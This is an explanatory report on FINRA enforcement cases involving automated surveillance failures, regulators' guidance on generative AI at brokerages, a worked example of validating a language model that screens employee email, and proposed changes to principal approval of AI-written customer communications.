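Velocity Clearing, by contrast, had far more alerts than its staff could handle. It had earlier switched off its surveillance for *prearranged trading*, in which parties agree on a trade beforehand instead of competing in the market. It did this even though other brokers had asked about more than 40 customers whose activity looked suspicious. When the firm switched the surveillance on, it generated over 10,000 alerts that nobody reviewed, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*. At times only one employee was responsible for reviewing alerts. The firm later added staff but gave them no written training or guidance, and they often closed alerts in bulk the day they appeared.

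Velocity replaced its surveillance system in July 2023. The new system generated about 15.2 million alerts, or tens of thousands per trading day. The exchange operator Cboe, which brought a parallel case, found that the firm closed nearly all of them without investigation or action. More than 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025. The new system could not help much because nobody had decided which alerts deserved attention or how to investigate them. Velocity agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant and pay a $1 million fine, of which $81,056 went to FINRA and the rest to various exchanges.

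A much smaller number of alerts can also overwhelm a firm. TradeStation Securities received about 100 alerts per trading day from 2016 to 2019, and two or three analysts who also had other duties were mainly responsible for handling them, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities*. At ten minutes each, 100 alerts would take nearly 17 hours, which is more than a full working day for two people.

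Records can hide the problem. TradingBlock's procedures required the reviewer to explain how they had resolved each alert, but reviewers routinely used a generic, pre-filled comment. Every alert therefore had an explanation, much like the "reviewed, no issues" entries in the order-router example. FindKnowDo's *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading* describes another case, in which several firms stopped reviewing alerts for almost four years. It argues that they should have had a process for detecting that the reviews had stopped.

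### Word lists that missed complaints

Many firms screen messages with a *lexicon*, a list of words and phrases used to flag messages for a person to review. Webull used one to find customer complaints. In December 2020, it received more than 88,000 written messages from customers, but the lexicon led to the review of only 15 as possible complaints. FINRA found the list too narrow. Webull's procedures made the problem worse because they excluded service issues that staff could readily resolve from the definition of a complaint, without explaining that such a message still counts if the customer expresses a grievance.

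Merrill Lynch surveyed customers who had called its support centers, and some of their comments were complaints that it had to report to FINRA. The firm screened the comments with a lexicon developed for consumer banking products, although it had another for finding complaints about its brokerage business. In June 2026, FINRA fined the firm $225,000 for failing to report thousands of complaints accurately and for its supervision of the surveys.

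According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints*, the lexicon missed more than 85% of the unreported complaints. The firm failed to report the rest even though the lexicon had flagged them, so a better word list would not have solved the whole problem. The firm discovered the failure itself, disclosed it to FINRA in 2024 and reviewed a year of surveys. It later suspended the comment field, which ended the faulty screening but also removed one place where customers could complain.

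### Who was responsible for the settings

Under FINRA's 2014 notice, principals are responsible for the criteria in their review software, but the settlements with Webull and TradingBlock show that this responsibility can have little effect in practice. Webull's procedures gave the approval decision to a principal, but the principals ended up checking only a tiny sample afterwards. TradingBlock had no procedure for its anti-money-laundering officer or other supervisors to check whether reviewers were resolving alerts properly.

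FINRA found that the firms' systems and the reviews of them were unreasonable. It did not specifically charge either firm with failing to put a named principal in charge of the software's logic. A firm could still reasonably infer from these cases that it needs such a person, because someone has to notice when a time limit is too short or an approval rule ignores a customer's age. Both settlements were with the firms alone, so neither disciplined the person who chose the settings.

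Law firms tend to draw broader rules from these cases. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* concludes from the Velocity case that FINRA expects "proper configuration, adequate staffing, and active oversight". The findings support all three, but they don't show how many analysts another firm needs or how many alerts each analyst can reasonably handle.

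### Would human reviewers have done better?

The firms' arguments rarely become public. A firm that settles on TradingBlock's terms promises not to publicly deny any finding, and Webull declined to comment on its case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trading App Webull Fined for Letting Amateurs Trade Options* (2023). But there is a good case for automation. If a principal spent five minutes on each of 100,000 applications, the work would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a month for 50 people working full-time. Webull had about 75 registered representatives in total.

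FINRA has also penalized firms for relying on staff reviews, which can miss problems too. TradingBlock's staff looked for suspicious movements of money by reading a report that listed, on average, about 5,100 movements in 1,400 accounts. The report did not show customers' income or assets, so staff could not easily tell whether a large transfer was unusual for a customer. Before Outset bought its surveillance system, its staff reviewed each day's trades by hand. That review could not reveal patterns across several days or accounts, and the firm failed to detect or investigate red flags such as a customer trading ahead of research reports.

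FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures* describes even weaker supervision at a trading system whose overnight session handled about 95% of overnight volume in US-listed stocks. The only monitoring was one employee's weekly review of two reports. FINRA fined the firm $550,000.

FINRA does not seem to object to automated review itself. It did not make Webull or TradingBlock return to manual review, and the improvements it listed at Webull were mostly extra checks within the approval process. To remedy its failures, Outset used more software, with better settings.

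It is less clear whether software can make the final decision. Rule 2360 requires a principal to approve each options account specifically and in writing, and the Webull settlement does not explain how an automated approval could satisfy that requirement. FINRA criticized what the system ignored and how little the firm checked, but did not rule on whether a well-tested system could approve accounts without a principal reviewing each one. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the criteria and sign off on the decisions, but signing off on 100,000 decisions means very little unless the system has been tested well.

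The settlements also set no acceptable error rate. FindKnowDo acknowledges that surveillance for manipulation can be difficult to get right. Narrow settings miss misconduct, and wide ones can hide it among false alarms. A firm can at least measure this trade-off on past trades, record why it chose a setting, and retest it when its customers start trading something new.

These cases concern approval criteria, alert thresholds and word lists, and none depends on the use of generative AI. A principal can read a word list and see that an obvious word is missing, or read TradingBlock's time limit and ask why it is measured in seconds. A language model that decides which messages are complaints has no comparable list to read, so the principal would have to rely much more on testing it with messages whose correct classification the firm already knows.

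## The 2024 notice on generative AI and the practices that followed

FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, usually called Notice 24-09 and dated June 27, 2024, explains how FINRA's rules apply to language models. The five-page notice covers generative AI, particularly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to summarize, predict and write language.

### What Notice 24-09 asks of firms

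The notice treats FINRA's rules and the securities laws as technology neutral, meaning they apply to generative AI "just as they apply when member firms use any other technology or tool". A firm cannot excuse a violation because the technology is new, but it also needs no special license to use a language model. Which rules matter depends on what the firm uses the model for, and FINRA warned that generative AI could affect "virtually every area" of a firm's obligations. For example, a firm that offers customers a chatbot must follow the rules on communications with the public, which apply whether a person or a program wrote the text.

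According to FINRA, a firm should evaluate a generative AI tool before deploying it and ensure that the firm can still comply with the rules when using it. The notice does not specify who should do the evaluation, how long it should take or how it should be recorded. The same rules apply whether the firm builds the tool or gets it from someone else, "including through embedded features in existing third-party products".

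The notice is most specific about firms that use generative AI in their supervisory systems. Their policies and procedures "should address technology governance", including model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA does not define these terms. *Model risk management* usually means finding out how a model could be wrong or misused, and limiting the damage. Accuracy is how often the model is right, and reliability is whether it stays right over time and across different kinds of messages.

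FINRA gives the review of electronic correspondence as its example of supervisory use, so it evidently accepts that firms may use a language model for this. Its statement on supervisory use does not cover a firm that uses a model only to summarize research for its staff, though the firm should still evaluate the tool.

FINRA also wrote that the notice creates no new legal or regulatory requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. The duty to evaluate a tool must therefore come from an existing rule, most obviously Rule 3110. That reading is easy to defend, because a firm that let an untested program screen its email would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable. But Rule 3110 does not mention model risk management, so to win a case against a firm with no policy on it, FINRA would have to show that the lack of a policy made the firm's supervision unreasonable.

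The 2024 notice refers readers to FINRA's June 2020 report on AI in the securities industry and a 2018 report on compliance technology. It explains that generative AI had since become much better at producing text and images.

### A vendor's model that the firm cannot inspect

Few brokerage firms could train a large language model themselves, so most will buy a product that contains one. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021), which covers outsourcing in general, gives the fullest account of their duties when they do. It repeats a principle from 2005 that outsourcing an activity does not relieve a firm of ultimate responsibility for complying with the rules on it. An activity that needs supervision and written procedures when the firm's own staff do it still needs them when a vendor does it. The notice also covers vendors' own suppliers, which matters for AI because the company selling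 an email-screening product may rent the underlying model from another company.

When a vendor's employees do work that requires registration, FINRA generally treats them as associated persons of the firm, and they have to register. If the vendor replaces those employees with a model, the safeguard of registration is lost, and the firm's own supervision has to make up for it.

FINRA has disciplined firms over faults in their vendors' systems. Some firms failed to oversee upgrades to a vendor's software for rebalancing accounts and allocating fees, and customers paid extra fees as a result. In other cases, vendors set the wrong default period for keeping emails, so their systems deleted messages that the firms had to preserve. The firms could have found these faults without the vendors' source code, by recalculating the fees on a few accounts after the upgrade or trying to retrieve an old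 email.

When a vendor keeps a model's design and training data secret, the firm can check the results instead, as with the order router. It can also decide which data go into the model, limit the actions that follow from its answers, or stop using the product. The vendor's accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the firm's tests, because the vendor probably measured accuracy on other companies' data.

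FINRA suggests contract terms that make this easier, such as timely notice of system changes that will materially affect the firm, and access to records for the firm and its regulators. It also suggests that firms review a product's default settings and work out how they will learn of, evaluate and test a vendor's changes. These are suggestions, like the practices in Notice 15-09. Morgan Lewis' *Outsourcing FINRA Outlines Onboarding and Supervision Suggestions for Use of Third-Party Vendors* (2021) calls the notice a "procedural roadmap" for brokers to "consider".

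A small broker probably can't persuade a large software company to announce every change to its model, so it has to test the product more often or use it for less important work. If the broker can't get enough evidence that the product does a particular job properly, it shouldn't use the product for that job, although FINRA doesn't say this so directly in either notice.

Embedded features are harder to manage because the firm may never have decided to use AI. A routine update could add an automatic note-taker, switched on by default, to a video-meeting program that staff have used for years. The firm's duties cover the note-taker, but somebody has to notice it first. The law firm Katten similarly writes in *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) that risks from outside providers become harder to police as vendors build AI into their software.

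### From "should address" to "may consider"

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, has a new section, *GenAI*, that is more specific than the notice about what firms can do. FINRA suggests a formal process for reviewing and approving uses of generative AI, involving both business and technology experts, and written policies for developing, using and monitoring it. It also suggests that firms test a model to learn its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy, reliability and handling of private information.

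The firm would continue monitoring the model once it is in use. This might include storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. FINRA is particularly concerned about *hallucinations*, which are inaccurate or misleading statements presented as fact. It also warns that outdated training data can skew a model's answers. For instance, a model trained on old documents could give staff an outdated version of a FINRA rule.

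FINRA says its observations in this section come from a survey of firms and its contacts with other regulators. The section reports no examination findings on generative AI, so it is better evidence of what FINRA considers sensible than of what has gone wrong at firms. It also has a short passage on AI agents.

Although the section has more detail, its language is softer than the notice's:

| Subject | Notice 24-09, June 2024 | Oversight report, December 2025 |
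|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A firm "should evaluate" tools before deploying them | It is "important for firms to consider" how they will comply when they evaluate tools, before testing and deployment |
| Generative AI used in supervision | Policies and procedures "should address" model risk management, data privacy and integrity, reliability and accuracy | Policies and procedures "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy |
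| Specific practices, such as logs | None listed | Firms "may want to consider" them |

FINRA does not explain the change in wording. It makes little difference to a firm's basic duty under Rule 3110. A firm that never checked the accuracy of a model reviewing its email, for example, would have a compliance problem under either wording. The 2025 section also lists Notice 24-09 among its resources and does not withdraw any of it.

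The softer wording is more useful to a firm that has left out one particular practice. Suppose a firm with 12 employees tests its model and reviews the results but has no separate framework for model risk. It could point out that in December 2025 FINRA called such a framework something firms "may want to consider". FINRA would then have difficulty arguing that every reasonable firm needs one.

Lawyers are already making FINRA's language firmer again. In *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance*, Betancourt (2026) told clients of the law firm Goodwin that compliant programs "should include" clear policies, supervisory processes for AI across the firm and AI-focused checks on vendors. Young (2026), in *AI In The Crosshairs*, called FINRA's suggestions "recommendations". Compliance officers who read these alerts will probably treat the suggestions as a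 checklist, so FINRA's phrase "may consider" could give cautious firms less freedom than it appears to.

### How firms use generative AI

In July 2025, FINRA (2025) published a chart of 14 common uses of generative AI at member firms, with a short definition of each. The chart does not rank or group them, but they fall into four rough categories:

| What the model does | Uses on FINRA's list |
|---|---|
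| Reads and condenses | Summarization and information extraction; sentiment analysis; translation |
| Finds and sorts | Database queries in ordinary language; classification; analysis and pattern recognition; converting unstructured data into standard formats |
| Produces something new | Drafting; coding; synthetic data; financial modeling and simulation |
| Deals with people or runs processes | Chatbots and question answering; personalization and recommendation; workflow automation |

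The FINRA report that followed in December listed summarization and information extraction as firms' top use of generative AI. FINRA gave no figures for how far ahead this use was or how many firms used generative AI at all. Firms had started with projects to save time, especially on internal processes and finding information. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* reports that many firms have since announced new approved tools for employees and customers, from basic search and summary tools to platforms with AI agents.

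Errors in AI-generated summaries can be hard to see, even though summarization sounds like a low-risk place to start. A careful reader may spot an invented figure, but has no reason to look for a customer's grievance that the model left out of the summary of a long call. A firm can find such omissions only by comparing some summaries with the originals.

### A worked example: screening employees' email

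In an example with invented figures, a firm with 400 registered people screens 40,000 emails a day against a word list. It wants to replace the list with a vendor's language model, which would mark messages for staff to review and give a one-line reason for each.

The principal in charge of email review evaluates the product with a colleague from the technology department. They learn that the vendor rents its model from a larger company, that the product does not review attachments, and that by default the vendor may use customers' emails to improve its service. The firm turns that setting off and keeps its existing review of attachments. The two colleagues also list what the model has to find, including complaints, customers' instructions and messages about money or securities, all of which Rule 3110 requires the firm to review, and signs of misconduct, such as a broker asking a customer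 to continue on a private messaging app.

Next, two experienced reviewers independently label 5,000 past emails and settle any disagreements. They deliberately include many known problem messages, so 250 of the emails need review, a much higher share than in ordinary email. The firm doesn't show the vendor the 5,000 emails, because the vendor could then adjust the model to pass the test.

A language model may give different answers for the same message. Mondaq's *AI Model Validation In Regulated Financial Firms* explains that this undermines traditional validation, which assumes that identical inputs should produce consistent outputs. Many tasks also have no single correct answer to test against. Email screening is easier to test because reviewers can usually agree on whether a message needs attention. The firm runs every message through the model three times and counts the worst result.

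| Result on the labelled messages | Language model | Old word list |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 250 that need review | 235 (94%) | 175 (70%) |
| Missed, of the same 250 | 15 (6%) | 75 (30%) |
| Wrongly flagged, of the other 4,750 | 190 (4%) | 285 (6%) |

Suppose 1% of ordinary emails, or 400 a day, need review. At these rates, the model would miss 24 of them and flag about 1,960 messages, of which 1,584 would be false alarms. The word list would miss 120 and flag about 2,660. The model is better on both measures, but at one minute per flagged message, the firm still needs about 33 hours of reviewers' time every day. The 6% miss rate is also an estimate, based on 15 misses in 250 messages, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 10%.

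The model did worse than its average on messages that suggested misconduct. It missed 10 of those 60, compared with 3 of 100 complaints and 2 of 90 messages about instructions, money or securities. Most of the ten were short and vague, such as "use my other number". The firm decides to keep part of the old word list running alongside the model to catch these phrases. It tests the combination on a fresh set of messages, because phrases chosen because of the missed messages would be likely to catch those same messages.

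The written procedure puts the principal in charge, with a deputy to cover absences. Reviewers must deal with flagged messages by the end of the next business day, and nobody may change the model's settings without the principal's written approval. Reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged messages a day. If the model alone did the screening at the test's rates, they would find about four missed messages a quarter this way, or about 20 if the model missed five times as many. Because this sampling would detect a decline slowly, the firm also sends 50 made-up problem messages through the system every week.

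For every email, the log contains the prompt, the model's answer, the time and the model version. When a person reviews a flagged message, the log also includes the reviewer's name, the date and any action taken. The model's one-line reason goes in the log too, but the firm does not treat it as evidence that anyone reviewed the message or as a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

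Eight months later, the vendor gives the 30 days' notice that its contract requires before it changes to a new model. The firm runs the labelled messages again:

| Messages that need review | Total | Old version flagged | New version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 100 | 97 | 88 |
| Instructions, money or securities | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Signs of misconduct | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| All | 250 | 235 | 238 |

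The new version misses 12 complaints instead of 3, mostly from polite customers who never use the word "complaint". Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would overlook this and accept the update. The principal asks the vendor to keep the old version running until it fixes the new one. If the vendor refuses, the firm will screen separately for complaints and have staff read a larger sample of customers' emails.

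Without the notice, the firm might have taken weeks to discover the change. If 20 of the 50 made-up messages each week were complaints, the expected number of missed complaints would rise only from about 0.6 to 2.4. If the firm noticed after three weeks, it would have 600,000 emails to consider screening again. The version record would show which ones the new model had handled, as long as the vendor's product reported its version correctly.

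### Does a reminder leave firms guessing?

The firm in the example had to decide for itself how many messages to label, how many misses to accept and how long to keep its prompt logs. The main criticism of Notice 24-09 is that reminding firms of Rule 3110 does not help them make any of these decisions. In Mondaq's *AI Compliance Considerations*, lawyers write that technology neutrality "places the burden on firms" to adapt old compliance frameworks to problems such as bias and models whose decisions are hard to explain.

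Vague recordkeeping rules can be expensive for firms to follow. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025), a request for comment on modernizing the rules for brokers' workplaces, listed AI among its key topics. In response, SIFMA (2025) complained about an Exchange Act requirement to keep communications relating to a firm's "business as such". SIFMA wrote that firms are unsure what this phrase covers, so they archive everything, down to messages such as "running 5 minutes late". Firms that are unsure which AI prompts to keep could easily do the same.

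Yet in the same letter, SIFMA praised FINRA's risk-based approach to supervising digital communications because it lets firms focus on the messages that warrant review and adjust their procedures as technology changes. These positions are compatible because an open standard suits decisions that should vary between firms, such as how many flagged messages to read, but is less suited to record-keeping, where a firm needs to know in advance whether it may delete something.

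The North American Securities Administrators Association, whose members include the US state securities regulators, also supports neutrality. NASAA (2025) urged FINRA to keep applying established principles "regardless of the technology used" and to prevent firms from relying too heavily on technology to supervise their staff. But it also made some requests specific to AI. It wanted firms to keep both the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. It did not want AI-written summaries to replace recordings that firms have to keep. It also asked FINRA to work out how to help firms deploy new technology safely.

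Technology-neutral rules also leave room for disagreement about how much to require. *Robert Cruz Comment On Regulatory Notice 25-07* called for "technology agnostic" record-keeping rules that cover only records that are easier to capture and keep. NASAA wanted FINRA to ask whether technology had made some records so easy to keep that firms had no good reason not to keep them.

The case against writing a special rule for AI is still strong. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" so broad that it would have covered some uses of spreadsheets with investors, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination* (2026). The SEC withdrew it in 2025 and now examines firms' use of AI under their existing duties. A narrow definition, on the other hand, can leave out new tools. Notice 24-09 does not mention AI agents, but FINRA was writing about them 18 months later.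 Rule 3110 covers an agent that moves money. If FINRA had adopted a rule in 2024 for tools that produce text in response to prompts, firms could now argue that it did not cover such an agent.

FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, defends the current approach. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes him as saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". But he also described firms' management of their models as a major focus for FINRA, and said firms need people who are accountable for the results. Technology-neutral rules require a firm to supervise a model, but most of the difficulty lies in judging how much supervision is enough.

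Published examples could help with that judgment without a new rule. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has issued AI guidance that gives examples of good and poor practice, sets no prescriptive requirements and adjusts its expectations to a firm's size and activities. In the United States, a public-private partnership with the Treasury has adapted a general AI risk framework for financial firms, as Young reports, though FINRA's examiners do not enforce it.

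For now, FINRA invites firms to request an interpretation of a rule or talk to the FINRA analyst who monitors them. It also promised in Notice 24-09 to consider guidance on specific uses. A private conversation can help the firm that asks, but a firm may hesitate to raise doubts with its regulator about a tool it already uses. FINRA would help most firms more by publishing an example of an email-screening test it considered inadequate, and explaining why, than by reminding them again that Rule 3110 applies.

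## Human approval of machine-written communications

When a firm uses a language model to write to its customers, the text falls under Rule 2210, FINRA's rule on communications with the public. The rule often requires a registered principal to approve a text before anyone outside the firm sees it. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, dated July 9, 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed to let firms decide which texts need this approval, partly because the requirement is hard to apply to AI.

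### What needs approval today

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written communications by their audience:

| Category | Audience | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A principal approves each item before use, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Risk-based review under Rule 3110 |
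| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | A principal reviews items under the firm's written procedures, not necessarily before use |

A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm. An advertisement on a public website is therefore a retail communication.

The main retail communications that do not need prior approval are posts in interactive online forums and texts that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Commentary on the day's market news and factual explanations of how a retirement account works are usually exempt. The firm must still supervise exempt communications as it does correspondence.

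The content standards cover all three categories. Communications must be fair and balanced, give a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and contain no false, exaggerated or misleading claims. They generally may not predict an investment's performance.

A firm must keep a copy of each retail communication, with the dates of use and the name of the principal who approved it. If no principal approved it before use, the firm must instead record who "prepared or distributed" it. If a program both prepared and distributed the communication, it is unclear whose name the firm should record.

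### FINRA's answers on chatbots and AI-created content

In May 2024, the month before Notice 24-09, FINRA added two answers on AI to its FAQ page for Rule 2210. Answer D.8 confirms that a firm is responsible for AI-generated messages, which must meet the same standards on content, supervision and record-keeping as messages its staff write.

In Answer B.4, FINRA wrote that a chatbot's messages to investors can fall into any of the three categories, depending on the nature and number of the recipients, and that the firm must supervise them accordingly. In a footnote, it added that the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also applies if the AI recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer.

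Answer B.4 is difficult to apply. A chatbot's reply to one customer looks like correspondence, but if the chatbot gives the same paragraph promoting a fund to 26 customers in a month, the paragraph has arguably become a retail communication that a principal should have approved before the first customer read it. The firm cannot know in advance which replies the chatbot will repeat, and FINRA does not explain how similar two replies must be to count as one communication.

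A cautious firm could have a principal approve a set of standard answers and let the chatbot choose among them. This would satisfy the rule but give up most of the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

In the July notice, FINRA acknowledged that prior approval can be difficult for AI-generated text, because the standard depends on how widely the firm distributes the text and whether it recommends or promotes something. The speed and volume at which AI may produce communications make this harder.

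### How many hours approval would take

Suppose a firm sends a monthly newsletter promoting its services to a million retail customers. At first its staff write one version for everyone, and a principal spends ten minutes approving it. The firm then has a language model write 5,000 versions, each for a different group of 200 customers. Every version is a retail communication that needs approval:

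5,000 versions × 10 minutes = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours a month.

If each can spend 120 hours a month on this work, the firm needs seven principals for one newsletter. Even if they only read each 500-word version, which takes about two minutes at 250 words a minute, the work would take 167 hours and leave no time to check figures against their source.

If the model writes for groups of 25 instead of 200, the firm sends 40,000 versions, eight times as many. Each version then falls within the 25-recipient limit for correspondence, provided the versions differ enough to count as separate communications, and the rule no longer requires a principal to approve any of them in advance. Counting recipients made more sense as a measure of risk when a person had to write each letter.

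### Errors that principals already miss

A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, as firms have to do for certain products and during their first year of membership. FINRA's results for these filings therefore give some idea of what gets past human approval. The July notice covers required filings from 2023 to 2025:

| Type of filing | Number | Share noncompliant |
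|---|---|---|
| All items filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| All items filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| New members' first-year filings, a subset of those filed before use | 1,295 | 69% |
| Certain fund rankings and comparisons, a subset of those filed before use | 1,315 | 13% |

These figures do not give principals' overall error rate. FINRA counts technical violations as well as misleading claims, and firms do not have to file most types of retail communication. FINRA also never sees the drafts that principals reject. New members account for more than four-fifths of the noncompliant items filed before use, so inexperience with the rule may explain many of the failures.

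Still, a principal had approved all of these items, including roughly 17,000 noncompliant ones that the public had already seen. Any alternative to prior approval should be compared with this imperfect record. The notice does not separate AI-written items from the rest, so it gives no evidence on whether principals find errors more or less often in AI-written items than in others.

### What Notice 26-14 would change

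Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that its communications meet the content standards. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff, document the training, monitor whether staff follow the procedures, and keep evidence of all this for FINRA. The existing standard for institutional communications is very similar.

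The firm would have to consider at least eight factors:

- the complexity of the product and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it;
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including anyone paid to contribute to or endorse it;
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services;
- whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another third party;
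- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person;
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
- the medium and method of distribution;
- any history of problems with communications at the firm or among its staff.

None of the eight mentions AI or the number of communications a firm produces. They are also little help in ranking the 5,000 newsletters, since every version promotes the firm's services and is tailored to a small audience. The firm would have to sort the newsletters by something that differs between versions, such as the complexity of the products in each.

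In its explanation of the proposal, FINRA suggests that firms consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review an AI tool. It also accepts that generative AI can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if the firm has "vetted, tested and monitored" it. That could allow one model to check what another has written, although the firm would remain responsible for both.

The content standards would stay the same, and a principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use. A principal would also have to approve any communication before the firm files it with FINRA, as now. Firms generally have 10 business days after first use to file retail communications that promote a specific mutual fund. If each of the 5,000 newsletters promoted a particular fund, a principal might therefore still have to approve them all, although customers could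 read them before then. Firms do not have to refile a template if they update only its statistics, but that exclusion would not cover newly written sales text.

The proposal would tighten one filing requirement. New members must file widely distributed retail communications in advance for a year after joining, but on average they make their first filing 111 business days into that year. FINRA would instead start the one-year period at the first filing, which makes sense given the 69% noncompliance rate.

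The proposal would also let firms file certain fund rankings and comparisons after using them instead of before. FINRA acknowledges that investors could then act on false information before anyone corrects it, though it considers the risk low. The same risk arises whenever a firm stops approving communications in advance, yet FINRA expects no "material loss of investor protections" from that change. This expectation is hard to assess because FINRA doesn't estimate how many misleading drafts principals currently stop.

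Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* points out that the proposal contains no safe harbor for lower-risk content. A firm that skips prior approval and publishes something misleading would have to defend both the text and its decision not to review it.

The comment period closed on September 11, 2026. FINRA reported in its October agenda that it was reviewing the comments and planned to file the proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The SEC would then have up to 240 days to decide, so prior approval could still be required into early 2028.

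On October 15, the SEC approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210 that lets brokers give investors performance projections and targeted returns under certain conditions, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. FINRA has not yet announced when the amendment takes effect. It does not change who approves communications, but it will make some of them harder to review. Until now, a targeted return in a retail message was usually a violation, so a reviewer or a program could spot the problem relatively easily. In future, someone will have to judge whether the projection suits its audience and whether the message explains the assumptions and risks.

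Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, could not support the original version without stronger protections for retail investors. Among other things, NASAA asked that these investors receive projections only when the broker is making a recommendation.

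### What a random sample can find

A firm that stops approving every item will probably check a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the items is faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* items in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The sample therefore contains at least one faulty item with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of items that are faulty | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
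|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a reviewer needs to sample roughly 3 divided by *p* items, where *p* is the fault rate. At a fault rate of 1%, that is 300 items. The total number of items hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. The firm in the example could check 300 newsletters in 50 hours, and 300 would be about enough even if the model wrote 500,000.

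Sampling works well for some typical machine errors but badly for rare ones, which can still be serious. If an update makes the model leave out a risk warning in 10% of newsletters, a sample of 30 will probably include at least one with the warning missing. If five of the 5,000 newsletters falsely promised guaranteed returns, they would reach 1,000 customers, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about a quarter of the time.

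The table also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in front of them. If they notice 80%, the chance of finding a 1% fault rate with 300 items falls from 95% to 91%. Here is how sampling then compares with approving every newsletter, if 50 of the 5,000 are faulty:

| Method | Reviewers' time | Faulty newsletters that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 5,000 before sending | 833 hours | About 10 |
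| Check 300 before sending and hold all 5,000 if any is faulty | 50 hours, plus the time to fix a held batch | 91% chance that the firm holds the batch; 9% chance that all 50 go out |
| Check 300 after sending | 50 hours | All 50 |

The timing of the sample matters more than its size. If the firm checks a sample after sending, it learns that something is wrong, but by then 10,000 customers have received a faulty newsletter, and some may have bought an investment because of it. The sample would contain about three of the 50 faulty newsletters, so the firm would still have to find the other 47, write to the customers and possibly compensate them. Checking the sample before sending avoids most of this at little extra cost. Firms can do this with newsletters, but not with a chatbot that has to answer at once.

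The proposal would also let a firm combine the methods, whereas the current rule requires approval of all 5,000 newsletters. Suppose 250 of them discuss complex products or include performance data. A principal could approve all 250 in about 42 hours, then check 300 of the remaining 4,750 in another 50. The total would be about 92 hours instead of 833, and the fully reviewed group probably contains most of the rare but serious errors.

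### What the commenters wanted

People who review communications for a living have good reason to support the change. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage group Osaic, writes in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that, in his experience, the current rule often requires the same level of review for communications with very different risks. He wants reviewers to concentrate on recommendations, performance information, complex products and promotional claims.

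The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT), which certifies finance professionals, also supports the proposal but doubts that firms can apply the factor on the preparer's qualifications. ICFDT (2026) argues that a supervisor can see whether a text includes performance data, but must often rely on the preparer's own account of their expertise. It argues that firms would therefore copy this factor into their procedures and ignore it. For machine-written text, ICFDT wants firms to assess the person who performed or supervised the validation and record that person's name.

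ICFDT also suggests giving more weight to credentials that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. It sells such credentials, including one in overseeing AI, and discloses this interest. Its suggestion about recording names is useful even without the credentials, because it would settle whose name to record when a program prepared the text. But a well-qualified person's name on the record does not show that they tested the model properly.

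State regulators were more worried. *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that a coalition of them urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokers use social media and AI to communicate with the public. NASAA (2025) had already warned of unintended consequences when firms use technology they do not "fully understand, vet, and test". Closer monitoring is compatible with less prior approval, but someone has to do the monitoring. The proposal relies partly on firms keeping evidence, which helps FINRA only when it asks to see it.

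Other comments came from individuals who work with financial models and compliance technology. One argument was that approving single messages makes little sense when a model can write thousands, so firms should have to prove that they control the model. They would test it for violations of Rule 2210 before use, monitor its output, and have people independent of the business challenge the results. Firms would still send high-risk messages to a human reviewer. This approach goes further than the proposal, which requires reasonable procedures but no particular test of the model. It would also help with chatbots, which a firm can test before launch even though it cannot approve each reply.

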